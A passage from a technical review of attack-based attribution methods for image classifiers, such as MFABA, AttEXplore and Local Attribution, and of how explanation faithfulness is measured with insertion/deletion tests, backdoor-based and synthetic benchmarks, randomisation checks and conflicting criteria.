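In *MFABA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a faster method of the same name, short for More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution. It runs one attack that raises the network's loss, a measure of error, until the predicted class changes. They allow a change to any other class because an attack aimed at a particular class may miss the nearest boundary. The attack usually needs 3 to 10 steps of size 0.01, with a limit of 50 steps.

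They present MFABA as a second-order method. For a step Δ from x^(k) to x^(k+1), the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss L is

L(x^(k+1)) ≈ L(x^(k)) + g^(k)·Δ + ½·Δᵀ H Δ,

where g^(k) is the gradient at x^(k) and H the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is too large to compute for an image, so they replace HΔ with the change in the gradient, g^(k+1) − g^(k). The two correction terms then combine into

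½ · (g^(k) + g^(k+1)) · Δ.

This is the trapezoid rule, a standard way to approximate an integral. Here it averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval, so MFABA computes no second derivatives. The attack computes nearly all of these gradients anyway, so the correction adds almost no computation. Two later papers with the same lead author, on Local Attribution and AttEXplore++, nevertheless describe MFABA as relying on higher-order derivatives that add to the computation.

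The trapezoid rule is more accurate than AGI's sum when the gradient changes smoothly. When a step crosses a kink, the trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends of the step. For example, if a step takes x1 from 1.4 to 0.8, the term min(x1, 1) falls by 0.2. AGI's sum gives 0, because the slope at the start is zero, and the trapezoid rule gives 0.3. But at (2, 1) in the two-feature model, the attack doesn't move x1 at all, so both rules give x1 an attribution of zero.

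MFABA comes in two versions. The "smooth" version moves every feature by the same amount, like AGI, and the "sharp" version moves each feature in proportion to its gradient. They can disagree even on a linear model. Take the score 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 1), with the decision boundary at a score of 2. Equal moves end at (0.5, 0.5) and give an attribution of (1.5, 0.5). Proportional moves end at (0.4, 0.8) and give (1.8, 0.2). Both satisfy completeness, but x1 gets three times the attribution of x2 with equal moves and nine times with proportional moves. The two versions got almost the same insertion scores in the paper's tests, so those tests give little reason to prefer either.

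Zhu and colleagues also found a problem with attributing the logit along an attack. In their example, the logits of three classes go from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The prediction switches from the third class to the second, but the third logit rises, so the attributions for the third class add up to a negative number even though it is no longer the prediction. The probability of the third class falls from 0.356 to 0.338, so MFABA uses probabilities instead.

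Some points on the straight line in BIG may have a lower loss than the original image, and Zhu and colleagues regard these points as harmful to the attribution. Leaving them out made the heatmaps in their paper cleaner, but it also breaks completeness, because the sum then omits any change in output along the skipped stretches.

To measure completeness, they report an "error rate", for MFABA and for a version that uses only the gradient at the start of each step:

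| Data and network | Start of step only | MFABA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.261 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.102 | 0.042 |

The numbers in the table presumably show the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in loss, as a share of that difference. The printed formula can't have produced them, because it divides the sum by the difference. A perfect result would then be 1, and a value of 0.012 would mean that the attributions account for only about 1% of the difference. If the table does show the relative gap, the trapezoid rule reduces the error in all three cases, as expected. The paper prints 0.01165 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

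### AttEXplore: attacks that also work on other networks

Few training images lie near a decision boundary, so the boundary's exact position may be partly an accident of training. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a transferable attack, designed to produce adversarial examples that also fool other networks. At each step, it makes 20 copies of the current image, adds noise to them and randomly rescales their frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture. It averages the gradient over the copies, takes a signed step and multiplies the step by the average gradient. Like SmoothGrad, it describes the network's average behaviour over altered images, so the scores need not add up to the change in output along the route. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) extends the method by treating high and low frequencies separately, and reports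 an average gain in insertion of 13.02% over AttEXplore.

### How fast the methods are

*MFABA* compares speeds on one RTX 3090 graphics card, in images per second:

| Data and network | BIG | Integrated Gradients | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.35 | 24.6 | 0.14 | 137.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 24.3 | 0.15 | 162.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.37 | 6.8 | 0.28 | 51.6 |
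| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.32 | 10.4 | 0.21 | 40.0 |

The paper's headline claim that MFABA is more than 101 times as fast comes from a comparison with BIG on CIFAR-10. MFABA is about four to eight times as fast as Integrated Gradients. Its speed advantage comes mostly from computing fewer gradients. By the paper's count, MFABA needs 3 to 10 per image and Integrated Gradients needs 30 to 200. AGI needs up to 800 because it computes two gradients in each of up to 20 steps for each of 20 classes.

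The figures measure how many images a method can process when it fills the card's memory, and MFABA can handle more images at once because it uses little memory. The difference may be smaller for someone explaining a single photograph. Pan and colleagues report that AGI takes about 15 seconds per image on an older card, and say that running the attacks on different classes in parallel would cut this to less than a second.

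*AttEXplore* reports a second comparison on a newer GPU, with 47.3 images per second for AttEXplore, 19.7 for Integrated Gradients, 3.4 for BIG and 0.88 for AGI. Integrated Gradients is about 22 times as fast as AGI here, close to the 24 times that *MFABA* measured on ImageNet with ResNet-50. But it is only 6 times as fast as BIG, compared with 18 times in that earlier test, so the settings probably differ. AttEXplore's speed is hard to explain. With 20 copies and 10 steps, it needs 200 gradients per image. If every gradient took the same time, Integrated Gradients would have needed about 480 steps to be that much slower than AttEXplore, well above the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues consider enough.

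### Local Attribution: keeping the attack close

An attack can produce images that tell the user little about the original. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to AGI and MFABA, as well as to Integrated Gradients, in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*. Their example is an input (6, 8, 6, 10) with a baseline of zeros. The midpoint of the line between them, (3, 4, 3, 5), would almost never occur in use, so they see no reason to trust the network's gradient there. They add that measuring how much the background of a cat picture matters makes little sense once the cat is gone. In their tests, two or more steps of an ordinary attack were enough to destroy the original prediction.

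However, they define out-of-distribution in an unusual way, as any point where the network makes a different decision than at the original input. An ordinary photograph of a dog would then be out-of-distribution when the input is a cat, while a meaningless pattern that the network labels "cat" would not. The images that AGI and BIG search for would also be out-of-distribution, since an attack succeeds when it changes the decision.

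Their method, Local Attribution, keeps every point x̃ inside a region around the input x:

|x̃_i − x_i| ≤ x_i / s.

A larger value of s makes the region smaller. At s = 20, each pixel may change by up to 5% of its own value. Bright pixels are allowed larger changes because Zhu and colleagues expect large values to be less sensitive to change.

Starting from a point x̃ in the inner half of the region, the method takes one signed step of size x_i/(2s) that raises the loss. It multiplies each feature's move by the gradient of the loss at x̃ and averages the products over many starting points. Zhu and colleagues also add terms from attacks aimed at particular false classes, because an untargeted attack weights each false class by its probability, so improbable classes barely affect its direction.

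The decision can change even within a small region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 moves by 0.0125 in one step at s = 20. That is about nine times the typical change per value in the adversarial examples that Wang and colleagues found for ResNet50. Many of Local Attribution's points are therefore probably out-of-distribution by its own definition.

### How a zero baseline comes back

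Local Attribution has no explicit baseline, but its formula behaves as if it had one. The following derivation is not in the paper. In the untargeted attack, feature i moves by

x̂_i − x̃_i = (x_i / 2s) · sign(∂L(x̃)/∂x_i),

where x̂ is the point after the step. The score multiplies this by the gradient ∂L(x̃)/∂x_i, and a number times its own sign is its absolute value. So the untargeted score is

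(x_i / 2s) · (average of |∂L(x̃)/∂x_i| over the points x̃).

A pixel's score is proportional to its value, so a pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 however strongly the network responds to it. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives the same result, except that it adds up the terms instead of averaging them, which doesn't affect the ranking. The terms for targeted attacks also carry the factor x_i/(2s).

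Local Attribution therefore assigns no importance to black pixels, just like Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Users of Integrated Gradients can see the baseline and change it, but in Local Attribution this limitation follows from the shape of the region. The untargeted score also has no sign when pixel values are positive, so it can't show that a feature counted against the class.

The formula for the region makes sense only for values of zero or more. The usual ImageNet normalisation makes many pixel values negative, and no x̃_i could satisfy the condition for those pixels.

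Near the input, Local Attribution is close to NeFLAG. On a linear model, NeFLAG scores each feature by the size of its weight, and Local Attribution multiplies that size by the feature's value. In the two-feature model at (2, 1), Local Attribution gives x1 a score of zero, because at s = 20 its region covers only values of x1 between 1.9 and 2.1, all in the flat part, and the attack moves only x2 in any case.

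Zhu and colleagues also tested a version without the factor x_i, which gives every pixel the same amount of room. Insertion and deletion scores both got worse on all four networks, so they kept the proportional region. This may mean that bright pixels really deserve more room. But a test that inserts pixels into a black image would favour the proportional region anyway, because inserting a black pixel changes nothing, so a method scores better if it ranks black pixels last.

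Their other tests raise further questions:

- On Inception-v3, insertion peaked at s = 10, but the main experiments use s = 20. Deletion was also better for smaller values of s. The main results are therefore not tuned to the best value on that network, and a region twice as wide might have improved them.
- Untargeted attacks alone gave better insertion scores than targeted attacks alone, with similar deletion scores. This doesn't contradict the argument for adding targeted attacks, but it doesn't support it either.
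- More samples improved insertion up to a point and made deletion worse.

The meaning of s is uncertain. The pseudocode uses s for both the number of target classes and the size of the region. If the experiments also used one value for both, the test of s changed them together, and the peak at 10 could be due to either. The settings also include a local space with a range of "1 pixel", with no explanation of how this fits the formula x_i/s.

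The proof that the scores add up to the expected change in the loss assumes that the starting points are spread evenly around the input. To avoid random sampling, the algorithm instead chooses them by attacking from the input. If the signs of the gradient don't change, the algorithm returns to the same point and adds the same gradient each time.

### Settings in place of a baseline

Attack-based methods free the user from choosing a baseline image, but each needs several numbers that affect where the attack goes:

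| Method | Attack | Size of a step | Steps | Further settings in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Towards sampled false classes | 0.05 | Up to 20 per class | 20 false classes |
| MFABA | Away from the predicted class | 0.01 | Up to 50 | "Smooth" or "sharp" steps |
| AttEXplore | Away from the predicted class | Set by a learning rate | 10 | 20 copies per step, perturbation rate of 48/255, noise in the frequencies |
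| Local Attribution | Both kinds | x_i/(2s), with s = 20 | 20, or 30 for one network | Number of false classes |

Some of these settings have little effect. When *AttEXplore* varied the number of copies from 10 to 60, the insertion score on Inception-v3 rose only from 0.460 to 0.468. The score varied by at most 0.006 between 5 and 30 steps, and raising the perturbation rate from 8 to 48 increased it by about 0.01. Varying the number of classes in AGI, by contrast, changed the insertion score on the same network by 0.15.

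The kind of attack can matter even more. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* put nine different attacks into AttEXplore and tested each on the same 1,000 images. The insertion scores were:

| Network | Lowest of nine attacks | Highest of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.395 | 0.534 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.271 | 0.438 |
| VGG16 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
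| MaxViT-T | 0.396 | 0.636 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.326 | 0.498 |

Results varied little across three random seeds, so the gaps come from the attacks themselves. An attack that works well on one network can do badly on another. For example, DIM beats the simple iterative attack BIM on ResNet-50 but does worse on MaxViT-T. The improved method, AttEXplore++, uses whichever attack did best on each network, so someone with a new network would have to repeat the comparison.

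On three of the five networks, the highest score came from an attack called MIG. At every step, MIG computes its direction with Integrated Gradients, which requires a baseline.

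## How faithfulness is measured, and which methods each test favours

Attack-based methods don't require users to choose a baseline image, but the insertion and deletion scores that rank these methods do, because a removed pixel has to take some value. *Back to the Baseline* tested how much this value matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 ways to replace a pixel. Some replacements used a fixed colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others used noise, shuffled the pixels or scrambled the image's frequency components.

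The deletion test's ranking of methods changed so much with the choice of replacement that a researcher could choose a replacement that made a favoured method look good. The insertion test's ranking was much steadier across 14,000 explanations. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion was less stable.

The two-feature model, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, shows how a replacement can decide the winner. The table gives the deletion score at (2, 1), with f in place of the class probability. Lower is better:

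| Replacement | x1 removed first | x2 removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Lower the feature by 0.1 | 1.475 | 1.45 |

A test that sets features to 0 favours Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, which ranks x1 first. A test that changes them only slightly favours the gradient, which ranks x2 first.

Insertion may be steady because most of its score comes from images unlike the training data. For each partly replaced image, *Back to the Baseline* measured the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. A large distance suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. Insertion starts from an image made up entirely of replacement pixels, and the steps that supplied 80% of its score mostly had large distances. For deletion, the steps that supplied 80% of the score mostly had small ones. The paper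 argues that insertion therefore favours whichever method gets the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps, almost regardless of the replacement. A stable ranking may then be little guide to how the network treats ordinary photographs. But the distance has no natural threshold, so the paper's summary that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images is more precise than the measurement allows.

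### A linear model with two sets of winners

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, *Back to the Baseline* proves which methods each replacement favours. If removal sets a feature to 0, the score falls by that feature's contribution, w_i·x_i. The deletion score is then

f(x) − (1/d) · Σ_j (d − j + 1) · c_j, with the sum over j = 1, …, d,

where c_j is the contribution of the feature removed at step j. The first contribution counts d times and the last only once, so the best order starts with the largest. Gradient × Input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all produce this order, because their scores are exactly w_i·x_i.

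So does RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with the insertion and deletion scores. RISE blacks out random parts of an image many times and records the class score each time. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. If each feature of the linear model stays visible half of the time, feature i gets

b + ½ · (w·x + w_i·x_i).

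Only the last term differs between features, so the ranking is the same as for occlusion.

The result changes if removal adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. The noise averages ½, so the expected score changes by ½·w_i regardless of x_i. The best order then depends only on the weights, which the gradient and SmoothGrad return. Removing the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score, not the largest first, as the paper claims, because noise with a positive average raises the score when the weight is positive. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that only the weights matter. If the noise averaged zero, the expected score of a linear model would stay the same and every ranking would tie.

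Neither replacement is wrong. Zero replacement tests what Ancona and colleagues call a global attribution, and added noise tests a local one.

### A baseline computed for the test

According to *Back to the Baseline*, a replacement should remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. Among the 11 standard replacements, those that removed more information, measured by the size of the remaining logits, also moved the image further from the training data. A ResNet50 assigned some images to a class with high confidence even when they were filled entirely with replacement pixels.

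The paper gives a case where filling the gaps with realistic content from a generative model makes the test result misleading. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. When the test removes the snow, the generative model restores it, so the class score hardly falls even though the attribution was right. In another example, a random selection of pixels and a more structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, and so to the same deletion score.

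The paper's alternative is to compute one replacement image for each network. Let h(x) be the features that the network passes to its last layer. The algorithm searches for an image that minimises

‖h(x)‖².

If all these features are zero, only the biases of the last layer determine the logits. To keep the result similar to natural images, the algorithm fixes the strength of each frequency component at its average in the dataset and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns lie. The images it found for nine networks looked very different from one another, so a replacement that is empty for one network may not be empty for another.

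This baseline gave a better trade-off than the standard ones. That result follows partly from the method, because the search minimises the features that determine the logits and the distance to the training data. The result also can't show that the baseline ranks methods more accurately, because the correct attributions aren't known.

Several papers subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, partly to try to get a more reliable measure. *Back to the Baseline* tested this difference with 12 methods and 10 replacements for removed features, and found that the resulting ranking of the methods also depended on the replacement.

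### Why published scores are hard to compare

The ranking of two methods can therefore differ between papers. On insertion, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), an attack-based method, beat Integrated Gradients by about 0.25 in the tests by Pan and colleagues, but by only about 0.05 in the paper on Local Path Integration, which used other networks. On deletion, Integrated Gradients did better than AGI in the first paper but worse in the second, where on ResNet-34 it did worse even than a random ranking. Scores also vary between papers for the same network. For AGI on Inception v3, Pan and colleagues reported an insertion score of 0.561 and Li and colleagues 0.480, although Li and colleagues averaged over black and blurred replacements.

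*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) identifies two further differences that can distort a comparison: which output a method explains and how the software processes the scores afterwards.

Which output a method explains affects comparisons with MFABA, the attack-based method that uses the trapezoid rule. MFABA attributes the class probability, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients and Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) as using the logit. Suppose the logit of the predicted class is x1, the logit of its only rival is −2·x2, and the input is (1, 1). An attribution of the predicted logit correctly gives x2 nothing, so it ranks x1 first. But the probability depends on x1 + 2·x2, so an insertion test that tracks the probability gives a score of 0.842 if x1 is inserted first and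 0.917 if x2 is. The logit attribution gets the lower score, even though it is correct, because the test tracks the probability instead of the logit.

The way software processes attributions also affects the test result, even when the network, the method and the replacement stay the same. For a network with output 3·x1 − 2·x2 + x3, Integrated Gradients from zero gives (3, −2, 1) at (1, 1, 1). If the software ranks features by these signed values, x2 comes last and the average output during insertion is 3. If it ranks them by absolute value, x2 comes second and the average falls to 2.

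Percentage gains can also mislead. Zhu and colleagues report that Local Attribution, which keeps the attack close to the input, improves insertion by 38.21% on average and deletion by 11.52%. An absolute gain of 0.15 in insertion score would be a 50% improvement over a competing method that scores 0.30, but a 25% improvement over one that scores 0.60. Any setting that lowers the competing methods' insertion scores therefore makes the same absolute gain look larger.

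### Planting the answer with a backdoor

Other tests avoid these problems by building a case in which the researcher knows part of the correct attribution. Yang and colleagues do this with a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker trains into a network so that a small pattern, the trigger, controls its prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, has five steps:

1. Retrain a classifier on data in which some images carry the trigger and a false label.
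2. Run the classifier on images with the trigger.
3. Compute an attribution for each prediction.
4. Replace the pixels that the attribution selects with the same pixels from the clean image.
5. Score the attribution methods on the result.

If a method has found the trigger, replacing a few pixels should undo the effect of the backdoor.

The main advantage over ordinary deletion is that the clean photograph supplies a natural value for every pixel, so a complete replacement ends with a real image instead of a black rectangle. Images in between may still contain a partial trigger, which the network may never have seen in training.

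Yang and colleagues judge benchmarks by four criteria. A benchmark should leave the network's function unchanged, keep the inputs within their usual distribution, provide an answer to check against and use a measure that responds to errors. Insertion and deletion tests don't keep inputs within their usual distribution. ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network on the altered images, solves that problem but tests a different network. BackX scores 3.5 out of 4, the highest in the comparison, but Yang and colleagues devised both BackX and the criteria.

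BackX also retrains a network, but before computing any attributions, so it tests them on the same network they explain. The drawback is that this network's prediction depends on an unusually simple cue, a planted trigger. A method that finds the trigger may still do badly on an image of a cow, where the evidence is spread over the animal and the grass.

The trigger's colour matters too, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would miss a black square but could find a white one. Testing with one kind of trigger isn't enough to judge how well a method works in general, so Yang and colleagues use several kinds of trigger and backdoor attack.

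### Photographs that cannot affect the score

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (CVPR 2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele construct inputs in which some pixels can't have influenced the output, so any credit given to those pixels must be wrong.

Rao and colleagues' test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. The network processes each photograph separately, with its own final classifier, so a class score from one cell can't depend on the other three. The measure is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. The bottom right photograph belongs to the same class as the top left one, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They computed 2,000 attributions per method on two classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18.

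The gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients were nearly perfect because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, both at the input and along the integration path. Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected photograph leaves the score unchanged. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradients, credited both photographs of the repeated class. Averaging the gradients over the whole grid discards information about which copy affected the score.

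RISE did badly, although it is among the best possible methods for a linear model under zero replacement. One reason is that it gives credit to features that have no effect on the score. In the two-feature model, if RISE keeps each feature half of the time, it gives 1.25 to x1 and 1 to x2. A third feature with no effect would get 0.75, because it shares masks with the other two. This credit hardly affects deletion, which uses only the ranking, but DiFull counts it as misplaced. The 1,000 random masks that Rao and colleagues used also left noise in the maps.

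DiFull doesn't test whether the scores within the correct cell are right, as its designers acknowledge. The gradient misses x1 in the two-feature model, but it would still pass if the model had a disconnected third feature. A map that distributed credit at random within the correct cell would also pass.

When Rao and colleagues let the network process the whole grid at once, the gradient-based methods put positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved them. On VGG11, with a blur 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 × 448 pixels, they located the correct cell better than Grad-CAM did. But maps blurred this widely give little information about individual pixels, and in this version of the test the network may actually use evidence from a neighbouring cell.

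### Networks with hand-set weights

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set their networks' weights by hand, so they know more about what the correct explanation is. They built 14 graph neural networks, which represent a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as connections. Each network outputs a positive score only if the molecule contains a particular group of atoms, called a motif. They tested each network on more than five million molecules without its motif and on molecules with it, and found no errors.

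A correct attribution should rank every atom of the motif above all other atoms. The test used up to 10,000 molecules with the motif per network, although the slower methods ran on at most 100. Each network came in two versions with different final steps. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other keeps the output between 0 and 1. The table shows for how many of the 14 motifs each method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule:

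| Method | Maximum | Output between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 11 |
| Sampled SHAP scores | 2 | 2 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0 | 0 |

The last three methods are designed for graphs. The gradient fails in the second version because the output is flat (saturated) once the network has detected the motif. In the version with the maximum, gradients reach only one copy of a motif even if the molecule contains several. Matuszek and colleagues count all copies as correct, although one would be enough for the prediction, so the low score in that column is partly due to how they define the right answer.

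Integrated Gradients has an ideal baseline here, unlike with photographs, because setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, and an empty molecule scores 0. It still failed in two molecules for one motif and in about 15% of the molecules for another. An atom outside the motif can raise the network's internal activations without ever changing the final prediction. The method fails because it scales all atoms down together, passing through inputs near the detection threshold where this atom does make a difference, and so gives the atom credit.

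A small function reproduces the effect. If f = min(x1·(1 + x2), 1) and each feature is either 0 or 1, x2 never changes the output. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) still gives attributions of (0.81, 0.19), because x2 affects the output at the points in between. The simpler function min(x1, 1) has the same output for all four combinations of features, but its attributions are (1, 0).

Matuszek and colleagues used this kind of difference to build a network on which Integrated Gradients fails. It makes the same predictions on real molecules as one of their 14 networks, but redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms spread the attribution across the molecule. The two networks differ on inputs between real molecules, so this doesn't violate implementation invariance. Two networks can therefore agree on every realistic input and still receive different explanations.

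They don't know how often trained networks behave this way, and they warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard. The motifs also exclude rings, which standard graph networks can't reliably detect. The benchmark is most useful for tracing an individual error to its cause.

### Randomising the network

Randomisation checks, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), don't require a known correct explanation. One check randomises a network's weights layer by layer, and another trains a network on random labels. Shih and colleagues used the first to test GANMEX. *Back to the Baseline* notes that the checks identified methods whose maps depended only on the input image.

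Yang and colleagues object that randomisation changes the function under study. This is a stronger objection to ranking methods with the check than to rejecting a method that fails it, because a map that stays the same when the network is randomised is suspect whatever the new function is.

How much a map must change to pass the randomisation check is less clear. For a linear model, Gradient × Input gives w_i·x_i. Randomising the weights changes the score of every non-black pixel but leaves black pixels at zero, so a white digit on black remains recognisable. The outline comes from the implied black baseline, so its survival doesn't mean that the method ignores the weights. Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A linear model's gradient changes with its weights, as the check requires, but the gradient still misses x1 in the two-feature model.

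### When the criteria disagree

If tests favour different methods, one response is to look for the most accurate test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this often misunderstands the problem, because the tests check different claims about the model. They prove that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings:

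- Infidelity measures how well the scores, used as slopes, predict the change in output when the input changes. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected features are removed. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the selected features remain. Lower is better.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can favour different explanations of the same prediction. Let f = x2 + 2·x1·x3, with all features at 1 and removal setting them to 0. The full score is 3. Removing x1 lowers it by 2 and removing x2 lowers it by 1, so comprehensiveness favours an explanation that selects x1. But x1 alone gives a score of 0 and x2 alone gives 1, so sufficiency favours one that selects x2. Both measurements are exact, and the tests favour different features because x1 affects the score only when x3 is present.

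Shanklin and colleagues describe eight criteria, including the insertion score, by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as favourable, and how to combine the responses. For insertion, the altered inputs are the partly restored images, a high class score is favourable, and the test averages the scores. The scheme covers only tests that change the input, so it leaves out tests such as ROAR.

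They argue that the purpose of an explanation should guide these choices, and apply this to credit in the United States, where a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons with SHAP scores relative to an approved applicant, and illustrated this with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the decision boundary, because the lender's notice should explain where the application fell short of approval. One example in the official interpretation of the regulation similarly compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. Users of heatmaps for photographs seldom have such a rule.

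The choice of score is harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the predicted risk by 4 units, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP gives each of the first two factors 2 units, so a notice that gives the top two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

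Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would work in this case but fail in another. If either of two problems is enough to trigger the full penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore take the example to show that the SHAP ranking needs to be justified, and they don't propose a rule to replace it.
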